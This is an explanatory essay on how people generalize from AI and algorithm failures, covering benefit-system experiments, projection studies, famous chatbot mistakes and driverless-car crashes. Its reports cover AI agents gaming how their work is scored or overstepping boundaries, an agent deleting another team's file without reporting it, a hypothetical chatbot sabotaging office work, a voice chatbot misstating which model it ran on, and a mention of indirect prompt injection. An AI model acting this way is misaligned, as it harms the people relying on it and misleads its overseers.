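*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) included the missing comparison, but it examined wrongdoing rather than the mistakes that Longoni and colleagues studied. In the first experiment, 720 participants read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and disrupted the whole department. In the other, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and continued working. Participants then rated how likely chatbot assistants in general, or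 human assistants in general, were to behave badly, on a scale from 1 to 7.

Reading about the sabotage raised the rating for chatbots from 2.74 to 3.93 and the rating for human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. Psychologists call this moral spillover, meaning that a judgment about one individual spreads to the group. The rise was larger for chatbots, but not by enough to rule out chance (p = 0.07). Manoli and colleagues acknowledge that this result is in tension with the earlier work on benefit systems.

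The tension looks milder when we compare each group's rating with the culprit's. The sabotage raised the bad-behavior rating of the guilty chatbot by 1.90 points and that of the guilty human by 2.63. The rating for chatbots in general rose about 63% as much as the guilty chatbot's, while the rating for human assistants rose about 31% as much as the guilty human's. People judged the human saboteur more harshly but generalized less from that person to other human assistants.

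In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". This time Ezal's misconduct worsened ratings of AIs in general when Ezal was an AI, but it didn't worsen ratings of humans in general when Ezal was human. Manoli and colleagues describe this as a double standard. It is partly reasonable, because people have met many humans and have firm views about them, so one more case of misconduct at work should barely change those views. Most people have much less experience of AI to weigh against a bad example.

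### Applying for benefits and trusting the agency

If people expect an algorithm to get their benefits wrong, they may not apply for them. To test this, Longoni and colleagues asked participants in three further studies how likely they would be to apply if they needed the service and their own state used an algorithm, or a person, to run it. The scale ran from 1 (likely) to 7 (unlikely), so higher numbers mean more reluctance.

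| Service | Participants | Reluctance if an algorithm runs it | Reluctance if a person runs it | d | Share of the gap that runs through expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 299 | 3.15 | 2.63 | 0.27 | 25% |
| Cash aid for families | 201 (parents or pregnant) | 3.97 | 2.93 | 0.55 | 30% |
| Consumer protection | 200 | 4.36 | 3.56 | 0.52 | 24% |

The last column, calculated by dividing two figures in the article, suggests that expected errors explain only a minority of the reluctance. People seem to have other objections to an algorithm deciding their claim. The answers are also stated intentions, which may differ from what people do. A parent with no money for rent may apply whatever they think of the software, and the average answer in the disability study was still on the willing side of the scale.

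The further objection may be loss of control. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave people in Britain descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions, some made by humans and some with AI. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control over it. Both fell sharply when the descriptions stressed that AI decisions are hard to understand or challenge, or that a government that comes to depend on AI can't easily go back. The AI didn't have to make a mistake for this to happen, so some of the reluctance to apply may have had little to do with the news from Michigan.

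The largest effect in the series was on trust in an agency. In Study 8, people read that either an algorithm or a person working for the police in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had failed at monitoring and preventing child abuse. They then rated how much they would trust the police in Rhode Island if that department used an algorithm or a person for the job. Trust was 2.52 out of 7 with the algorithm and 4.02 with the person (d = 1.13).

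Longoni and colleagues take this as a warning that such failures may harm trust in government. But they asked a narrower question, about a department that used the kind of tool that had just failed somewhere else. A Rhode Island resident who gave a low rating might still trust the same department if people did the job.

The effect of a story also depends on whether it attributes the failure to an algorithm, a person or a brand. Longoni and colleagues added the brand version in Study 7. Participants rated the chance of a similar failure at 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. Most people who read the brand version assumed that humans had made the decisions. A headline about a company's mistake may therefore do less harm to other companies than a headline about its algorithm, even if both describe the same event.

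### Is it overgeneralizing?

The experiments show that people generalize more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. The article's subtitle calls this "overgeneralizing," but showing that people generalize too much would require measuring how much one system's failure reveals about another's.

Suppose one benefit system in five is badly flawed. If the systems in Michigan and Arkansas have nothing in common, news that Michigan's is flawed leaves the chance that Arkansas's is flawed at 20%. But suppose there is an even chance that the two states bought the same software, in which case either both systems are flawed or neither is. The same news then raises the chance for Arkansas to 60%. Clerks in different states can't be copies of each other, so a reader could reasonably conclude more about other states from news of a flawed algorithm than from news of a clerk's errors.

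Longoni and colleagues argue that the systems are probably not alike, because agencies either build their own or hire various contractors. This is a fair reason to doubt the inference for the systems they wrote about, but it is based on how agencies obtain software, not on a test of whether the software fails in the same ways.

The rating scale can't show whether people's trust was calibrated either. Participants rated how likely the next algorithm was to "make wrong calculations". Any system that handles thousands of claims will make some, so someone who answered 7 for both algorithms and people would have been right. To measure calibration, the researchers would have had to ask what share of calculations the next system would get wrong and compare the answers with a real system's record.

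Researchers have begun to measure how similar the errors of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly and counted how often they had picked the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

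Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern has continued since 2025, a failure by one leading model has become a better indicator of the others' weak points.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even two students who had never met would agree on them more often than chance predicts. For algorithmic transference, the relevant comparison is between models and people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because a surprising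 event can make all forecasters wrong at once, which makes their errors correlate. A fair test would need people and models to answer the same questions.

Similar errors across models do the most damage when a person can't get a second opinion. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, each using a model picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Careful human recruiters would no doubt have rejected some of those applicants too, as unsuited to the job. But someone wrongly refused a benefit could face the same problem if every office they turned to relied on similar models.

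This matters more for agencies that now build services on a handful of commercial models, because their systems may depend on the same model even if they have different names and contractors. It does not apply directly to Arkansas or Michigan, whose older systems did not use language models.

### When models fail at very different rates

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing a comparison that points to the opposite conclusion. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, cheat at ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes what counts as cheating, such as tampering with whatever scores the work or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another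 team was still using and finished without reporting it.

Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Anyone who read about one agent cheating and concluded that all agents cheat about equally often could be wrong by a factor of up to 78. Readers can't reliably judge an agent by its maker either, since another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs. Small differences in the ranking mean little because the estimates are imprecise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

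A low rate of cheating does not make a model safe in other respects. Faisal reports that the models rank differently on indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to it.

These results are compatible with the work on correlated errors because the two measure different things. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, so two models can score high on their measure even if one is wrong far more often. Gray Swan measured how often each model failed. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives an example of a shared failing. The British government's AI Security Institute ran security tests on five leading models, and all five took forbidden shortcuts.

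A reader who hears that one AI agent cheated is right to suspect that others sometimes do, but has learned little about how often. Participants in the benefit experiments may have been judging whether other systems ever fail or how often they fail, and the single rating they gave doesn't show which.

### The algorithm's fault and the officials' conduct

The headline in Study 1a was about what happens when an algorithm cuts your healthcare. The algorithm produced the figure of 32 hours, but people working for Arkansas chose to use it, and the state cut Dobbs's care without hearing from her first. A better formula might have given her more hours and still left her with no way to object, whereas with a proper appeal she could have challenged the bad formula before she lost the care. Data & Society's *Dispelling Myths of AI and Efficiency* (2025) makes the general point that decisions by government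 AI reflect flawed assumptions and particular policy choices.

From the mid-2010s until 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme looked for overpaid welfare by spreading the income a person had reported for the whole year evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone might earn A$26,000 in six months of work, then claim benefits for six months with no income. Averaging made it look as if they had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight for which they had truthfully reported nothing. The government then demanded money back unless they could prove otherwise.

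The computer did that division correctly. The fault lay in the rule, which was unlawful, and in the people who adopted and kept it. A royal commission said so in 2023, when it criticized ministers and senior public servants. Anyone who distrusted other governments' software because of Robodebt would have been mistaken, unless that software also averaged income, but they would have had much better grounds for distrusting the department.

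The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved both a faulty algorithm and harsh decisions by officials. The tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded money back from them. To choose which claims to examine, it used a risk-scoring model that took nationality into account, which was a fault in both the model and the decision to build it that way. But officials also made parents repay a whole year's support over small paperwork mistakes, which no algorithm required. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

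If trust in government fell after either scandal, researchers could not tell from the fall alone which of these faults people were reacting to. In the Netherlands, the pandemic was under way when the cabinet fell, so its effects would also be hard to separate from the scandal's. Researchers could rule out differences between the people in each poll by interviewing the same people before and after, as Eiser and his colleagues did around Chernobyl, but those people would still have heard about the software and the officials together.

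The benefit experiments also don't separate reactions to the software from reactions to the officials. Stories where an algorithm is at fault don't mention the officials who bought it, while in stories where a person is at fault, that person is an official. A better test would describe the same wrong debts to every participant and independently vary whether software or clerks calculated them and whether officials corrected them when people complained.

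## Strange mistakes on easy tasks

In August 2024, people were sharing a ChatGPT mistake that hardly any adult would make. When someone asked it how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", it answered two. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* reproduces an exchange from the magazine *Inc.* in which the user spelled the word out and counted three. The chatbot replied that this was a clever way of splitting the word, but the answer was still two.

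The benefit experiments examined what people conclude about other systems when one system fails. The strawberry error raises a similar question about other tasks, such as whether anyone should trust a chatbot with a tax return if it can't count the r's in "strawberry".

A person who miscounted the r's in "strawberry" probably couldn't be trusted with harder tasks, but language models receive text in a different form. *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (legoktm, 2024) explains that software first cuts the text into chunks called tokens and replaces each one with a number. The version used with GPT-4 splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", which reach the model as 496, 675 and 15717, so it has no individual letters to count. When legoktm typed the word with a space after each letter, ChatGPT found all three r's, though this did not always work.

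### Judging AI by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, study what they call human projection, the habit of expecting tasks that are easy or hard for humans to be easy or hard for AI too. Their model starts with how people judge one another. A teacher assumes that each student has some level of math ability, and that the chance of solving a problem rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The teacher therefore treats failure on an easy problem as strong evidence of low ability, because able students almost never fail one, and success on a hard problem as strong evidence of high ability.

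Suppose a student is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong students solve 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak students solve 80% and 20%. One result should then change the teacher's expectations as follows:

| What the teacher sees | Chance that the student is strong | Expected success on another hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% |
| A hard problem solved | 75% | 50% |
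| An easy problem solved | 55% | 42% |
| A hard problem failed | 33% | 33% |
| An easy problem failed | 5% | 22% |

This is sound reasoning about students, and the designers of standardized tests use models of the same kind. It can go wrong with AI because people may have the wrong idea of which problems are easy for it. Dreyfuss and Raux write the mistake as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

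The weight λ (lambda) is the degree of projection. At 0, a person correctly judges how difficult a task is for the AI, and at 1 they assume it is as difficult for the AI as it is for people.

Projection can also produce overtrust. Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT passed an MBA course in operations management at Wharton, a leading American business school. A person who could pass it could surely count the letters in a word, so a user who projects will see no need to check the chatbot's counting.

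### ChatGPT and 414 school mathematics problems

Dreyfuss and Raux compared ChatGPT 3.5 with adults on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schools. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% of the problems correctly, while the adults averaged 67%. But ChatGPT missed about one problem in five whether the adults found the problems easy or hard.

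Those scores come from the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, and later models are far more capable. The experiment is still useful for what it shows about the people who had to predict the scores.

Dreyfuss and Raux asked 911 people to attempt ten problems each and estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved them. The average estimate was 80%, very close to ChatGPT's real score. But people expected about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, when ChatGPT scored about 80% on both. They overtrusted it on easy problems and undertrusted it on hard ones, and these errors largely canceled out in the average. The variation in their trust didn't help them identify wrong answers.

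In the next part, 809 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a hard problem. They then saw it succeed or fail on a different problem, either one of the easiest or one of the hardest, and revised their estimate. Success on a hard problem raised the estimate by about 13 points more than success on an easy one, going by the slopes that Dreyfuss and Raux report. Failure on an easy problem lowered it by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one.

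Difficulty therefore mattered more when ChatGPT succeeded than when it failed, so an impressive success may distort people's expectations at least as much as an embarrassing mistake. However, people were always predicting how ChatGPT would do on a hard problem. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that success on another hard problem may have seemed more relevant because the two were alike, in which case some of the 13 points would not reflect beliefs about general ability.

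*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes an earlier study by Papenmeier and colleagues that had a similar result. People thought a predictive model was less accurate when it made errors on tasks labeled "easy" than on tasks labeled "difficult" or "impossible".

### Morgan and the black box

People might stop projecting once they have seen enough of an AI's results. In a second experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux gave participants 60 problems, half of them easy for people (78% success) and half hard (23%). The AI solved 66% of each kind. For each problem, participants chose a human or the AI to solve it and saw whether their choice succeeded. They then decided who would solve ten more problems of each kind. The best plan was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI.

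In the model, someone who projects completely will never settle on that plan. If the AI beats humans on hard problems, they conclude that it must be better at easy ones too, so they end up using it for everything or for nothing. Someone who stops using AI can stay away indefinitely, because they no longer see results that might change their mind. A person who abandoned ChatGPT over "strawberry" could be in that position.

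Dreyfuss and Raux expected more projection when the AI seemed more human. They introduced it to 59 participants as Morgan, with a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing. Another 58 participants read about a "black box" with no human features. In the Morgan group, 34% used the AI for everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group, and 55% chose the best plan, compared with 73% in the black-box group.

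These groups were small, but an earlier sample of 309 people also relied on the black box for everything less often than they relied on Morgan for everything. In that sample, the black box did not lead more people to the best plan, apparently because many participants misjudged which problems were hard for humans. For the second sample, the researchers labeled the problems "grade school" and "high school".

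Overtrusting the AI lowered the expected score modestly. Someone who used it for all 20 final problems could expect 13.2 correct answers, compared with 14.4 under the best plan and 10.1 for someone who refused to use it.

Dreyfuss and Raux cite other research finding that humanlike features make people trust machines more. Their own experiment suggests that such features also lead people to expect a human pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Presenting the AI as a black box lowered people's initial expectations of it, but that did not fully explain the difference in how many people used the AI for everything. Morgan and the black box differed in name, logo, typing effect and description, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

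### Equally useless answers from a parenting chatbot

The third experiment used a real chatbot, Dewey, on ParentData.org, a website about pregnancy and parenting created by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey finds the closest match to a parent's question in a stock of questions with human-checked answers, and shows that match's answer rather than writing a new one. When it goes wrong, it typically gives a good answer to a different question.

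Some of these mismatches are stranger than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is useless, but a person might misread the question that way. An answer about brands of baby food is just as useless, and the mistake is much harder to understand. Dreyfuss and Raux searched Dewey's records for pairs of failures like this where users had asked the same thing in different words. They had parents rate how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable human would be to make the same mistake. They kept five pairs whose answers were about equally useless but differed in how understandable the mistake was.

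They then showed 905 parents and prospective parents three good answers from Dewey, followed by two failures. One group saw understandable failures and the other saw strange ones. Both groups lost confidence, but the drop in their estimates of Dewey's accuracy was 80% larger after the strange failures, and the drop in trust was 75% larger. When offered a choice between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, 49% of those who saw understandable failures chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw strange ones.

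Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of those who had seen understandable failures used Dewey (about 15 of 451), compared with 1.3% of those who had seen strange ones (about 6 of 454). This is much weaker evidence than the choice of link. With one fewer user in the first group, the p-value would have risen from 0.045 to about 0.07, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The researchers recognized returning users by their IP addresses, so they would have missed anyone who came back on a different connection.

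Dewey's answers are usually good, and Dreyfuss and Raux argue that a strange mistake is no better evidence of its overall quality than an understandable one. Strange mistakes may also do less harm than nearly correct answers, which are easier to accept without noticing the error. A parent who asks about car seats and gets an answer about baby food knows at once that something is wrong, as does anyone whose search engine recommends glue for pizza.

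The parents' reaction has some merit, though. A badly built matching system would presumably produce more bizarre matches than a good one, so a bizarre match could be a sign of poor quality. The experiment used only one chatbot, so it can't show whether this is true.

### What people infer from one answer

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) covered a much wider range of subjects, with questions from 79 tasks including law, literature and logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments.

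For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, wrong answers had more influence. A statistical model trained on the judgments put the average chance of a revision at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The model also predicted a pattern much like human projection. A correct answer to a basic question about color was unlikely to affect expectations about advanced chemistry, but a wrong answer was more likely to lower them.

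*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports more spillover between tasks. It suggests that users form one overall impression of an assistant and apply it to everything the assistant does, which can lead them to rely too much on its weak features and too little on its strong ones.

Vafa and colleagues found some failures that would surprise almost anyone. Meta's Llama-2 70B solved an economics problem but failed at basic arithmetic. It kept track of soccer players as they swapped positions, then got a nearly identical problem wrong. It correctly answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but couldn't tell which of two actions was wrong. People who saw the successes became more confident that the model would correctly answer the questions it failed.

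Because of such surprises, a more capable model can serve its users worse than a less capable one. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus may trust it with all mathematics. If they then ask it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, a third of its answers will be wrong. The first model would make no mistakes if the same user recognized its limits and asked it only arithmetic questions.

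Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models by scoring, from 0 to 1, how well people's predicted expectations matched each model's answers. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. When wrong answers counted so heavily that a person should use a model only if 99% sure it would be right, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379. But the highest score under that rule was 0.392, and the difference could be due to chance. GPT-4 still ranked first when the required confidence was 90%. The individual surprises are therefore better established than the claim that stronger models are worse for cautious users.

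### Do newer models fail where people would?

Those models are also long out of date. If newer models fail mostly on tasks that people find hard, projection is now a better guide than it was with ChatGPT 3.5.

On some tasks, models do tend to be more accurate on the questions that people find easier. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether models could predict the results of scientific experiments. The models were more accurate on experiments that people had rated as easier to predict, whereas the models' own confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. *The Shared Word* (2026) found that models generally did better on Dutch word puzzles that more people had solved. One model, Aya Expanse 32B, got 47% right when all three human attempts had succeeded and 18% when all three had failed. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest exception, solving 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human attempts had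 failed. The researchers looked through those puzzles and found no single explanation.

The link between what people find difficult and what a model finds difficult may also weaken as the model improves. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used competition mathematics problems whose difficulty had been measured from secondary school students' results. They trained a simple program to predict from a model's internal activity which problems it would solve. The correlation between this predicted difficulty and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to 0.45 when GPT-OSS-20B put more effort into reasoning. But the predictions also became less accurate, so worse measurement may explain some of the drop.

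Studies give mixed evidence on whether larger models become more humanlike. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found that larger models came closer to people in which of seven confusing sentence types they had the most trouble with. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models resembled one another more than any of them resembled people in which word puzzles they found difficult. What people find difficult now seems to be a useful but unreliable guide to what models find difficult, and its value depends on the task.

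Newer models still make mistakes on easy questions. Researchers call this uneven pattern "jagged intelligence", which *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) explains as a jagged boundary between what AI can and can't do.

A popular example from 2026 began with a post on Mastodon, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). A user wanted to wash a car at a car wash 50 meters away and asked four AI assistants whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. In *The Model Says Walk* (2026), six of seven models made the same mistake when the car wash was 100 meters away. Changing or hiding the distance moved every model toward driving, which suggests that the short distance misled them.

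The answer also depends on instructions that the user may never see. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 attempts when given a short set of instructions on how to reason. When the same instructions were part of each of two longer prompts, the model answered correctly in none of 20 attempts with one prompt and 6 of 20 with the other.

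In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 questions with similar traps, such as a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight models did so less than 30% of the time. The researchers rewrote and selected questions to make a strong model fail, so these results don't show how often models fail in everyday use. Many models that failed could supply the relevant knowledge when asked about it without the distracting details.

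Some uneven results matter more than those on puzzles. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated long document-editing jobs in 52 professional fields, and even leading models corrupted an average of 25% of the content. A person who could do advanced professional work would rarely damage a file that badly without noticing, so a user impressed by a model's expertise may not think to check. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites the 2026 AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field, which found that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

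### When an easy mistake is a fair warning

Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection a bias. Most users know little about how an AI works or what it was trained on, so how hard a task is for humans is a natural starting point for guessing how well the AI will do it. Learning how the AI performs on each task separately would avoid false inferences but could take much longer, and people might miss out on a useful tool in the meantime.

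A mistake on an easy task is most informative about a harder task when both require the same skill. A chatbot's miscounting of letters matters to someone who wants help with a crossword or with checking a long serial number, but much less to someone who wants a summary of a report. The car-wash mistake is a broader warning because nearly every practical plan depends on something unstated. A person planning a move or a building project has more reason to worry about that error than about "strawberry", although Wu and colleagues found that simple changes to the prompt prevented many such failures.

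A mistake on an easy task also gives people reason to be careful with other easy tasks. Participants in the mathematics experiment overestimated ChatGPT most on the problems that people found easiest, and those are the answers a user is least likely to check. News of the strawberry error could improve calibration if it led people to check answers to easy questions more often. Dreyfuss and Raux can't tell whether it would, because they asked participants to revise their estimates only for hard problems.

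Once a mistake is famous, a correct answer to the same question may reveal little about whether the weakness is gone, so a new example is a better test. In December 2025, Gülen's *GPT-5.2 still counts two r's in strawberry* reported that the error still occurred in a much newer model. OpenAI later announced that ChatGPT could "at long last" count the letters. 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many 'R's are in 'strawberry'* confirmed this and found that ChatGPT now answered the car-wash question correctly too, but that it repeatedly counted only one r in "cranberry". The article mentions suspicions that OpenAI had programmed in the answers to the two famous questions.

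People may also blame the wrong model. In September 2026 a video spread online in which ChatGPT's voice mode miscounted the e's in "seventeen" as three and stuck to that answer while the user repeatedly corrected it. The chatbot had said it was running on GPT-6, but *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee identified the model as the older GPT-Live-1. Voice mode could pass questions to a more powerful model but hadn't done so here, even after the user's repeated objections. The video was therefore poor evidence about GPT-6 but a good reason to trust voice mode less.

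## Crashes of driverless cars

Driverless cars are easier to judge than ChatGPT's letter counting. Outsiders don't know how often people ask ChatGPT to count letters, so they can't turn the strawberry mistake into an error rate. Operators of driverless cars record every mile, and federal rules require them to report crashes, including many that a human driver would never report to the police. Pollsters have also asked Americans about the cars since 2016, before and after two crashes that made national news.

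### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

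The car detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact, according to preliminary findings reported by KQED. But the software could not reliably classify her as a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian, and it predicted her path wrongly. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* explains that the design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to brake safely. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking.

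The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Police had found that the operator was watching an episode of *The Voice*. Uber had relied on this one person to catch the errors of its defective software. The NTSB also faulted the company for poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, and Arizona for weak oversight.

The death was fairly strong evidence against Uber's system. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, and Uber's test cars had covered only a few million. If average human drivers had covered 3 million miles, the chance of at least one death would have been around 4%. That figure makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it was, because several companies were testing cars and a death involving any of them would have made the same headlines. The death was also almost no evidence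 about the other companies' software.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a driverless car and fled. The driverless car, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, also hit her. According to Cruise, the software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath and seriously injuring her.

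The human driver caused the first collision, and the car made the injuries worse. In a separate failing, according to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), Cruise's staff did not disclose the dragging when they met with the agency the morning after the crash. The DMV gave this as one of its reasons for suspending the company's driverless permits on October 24.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) summarizes the firm's conclusion that staff did not intend to deceive regulators, but left out vital information because of bad decisions, technical trouble and an "us versus them" attitude. Staff had meant to show officials the whole video, but Fortune (2024) reports that poor internet connections sometimes prevented this, and that nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging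 aloud. Cruise gave journalists an incomplete video because it was intent on blaming the human driver.

A legal commentary from Stanford CIS (2024) noted that Quinn Emanuel was still reviewing documents and had been unable to interview some people, partly because Cruise had laid off so many. The caution was justified, since Liedtke (2024) reported that the Justice Department was already investigating. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 fine. Someone who trusted Cruise less after this was responding to good evidence, much of it unrelated to how the car drove.

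### What the polls recorded

Since 2016, the American Automobile Association (AAA) has polled drivers on whether they would trust a fully self-driving vehicle to drive them, would be afraid to ride in one, or are unsure. The early figures below come from The Christian Science Monitor's *Study* and its later *Self-driving cars still seem scary to most Americans*, and from Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018). The April 2018 figure is from AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018).

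| Poll | People | Afraid | Would trust | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | 75% | 20% | – |
| Early 2017 | – | 78% | 19% | 4% |
| December 2017 | – | 63% | – | – |
| April 2018, after Tempe | – | 73% | 20% | 7% |
| January 2019 | 1,008 | 71% | – | – |
| January 2020 | 1,301 | about 60% | 12% | 28% |
| 2022 | – | 55% | – | – |
| January 2023 | 949 | 68% | – | – |
| January 2024, after Cruise | 1,010 | 66% | 9% | 25% |
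| January 2025 | 888 | 61% | 13% | 26% |

Most of these polls have a margin of error of about 4 points, so two of them must differ by about 6 points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

Fear of driverless cars rose by 10 percentage points between December 2017 and April 2018. Among Millennials, who had been the most accepting, it rose from 49% to 64%. AAA (2019) found overall fear almost unchanged in January 2019, so the increase lasted about nine months or more.

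The effect of the Tempe crash is still hard to isolate. Five days after Herzberg's death, a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system crashed in California and killed its driver, and AAA attributed the rise in fear to "incidents" in the plural. The size of the rise also depends on the starting point. Fear had dropped 15 points during 2017, for no obvious reason, and even after the two deaths it was slightly lower than at the start of that year. Without AAA's December poll, fear would seem to have declined slightly after the Tempe crash.

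Nobody can follow the effect past January 2019, because AAA then replaced telephone interviews with a panel who mostly answered online. AAA's *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) warns against comparing the results with earlier ones. In the table, the share who were unsure is four times as high in 2020 as in 2018, presumably because ticking "unsure" on a screen is easier than saying it to an interviewer. As a result, fear and trust both appear to have fallen. AAA later advised against comparing any poll before 2021 with those that followed.

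The Cruise collision had no visible effect on fear of self-driving cars. Puma's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars on the Rise* reports that fear had already jumped from 55% to 68% by January 2023, nine months before the collision. Carey's *Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future* puts it at 66% three months after the collision. A year later it was 61%, according to InsideEVs, and Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that trust had risen from 9% to 13%. It's possible that fear would have dropped sooner without the collision. But the collision apparently didn't shake trust, although Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive engineering, had predicted in Claims Journal's *Robot Ride Fears Escalate Following High-Profile Roadway Deaths* (2018) that any incident involving a self-driving vehicle was likely to do so.

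Brannon guessed that the relevant events in 2022 were crashes in which people relied too heavily on driver-assistance features in ordinary cars. These features don't make a car driverless, but many people are unsure of the difference. In the 2023 poll, 22% expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car without supervision, and nearly one in ten believed they could buy a car that would drive while they slept. Some of the fear that AAA measures may therefore come from driver-assistance features rather than driverless cars.

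The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) avoids the change of method by using a separate series of surveys, which asked licensed drivers with some knowledge of automation the same questions for seven summers. Their comfort with robotaxis (driverless taxis) declined over the period, while their comfort with driverless trains grew. In the same years, robotaxis went from a small trial to a service covering millions of miles a week. More recently, opinion seems to have been flat. Pavlov's *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* reports that 58% of Americans could correctly define full automation in 2026, up from 43% two years earlier, but that the market research firm J.D. Power's index of confidence in it had not changed.

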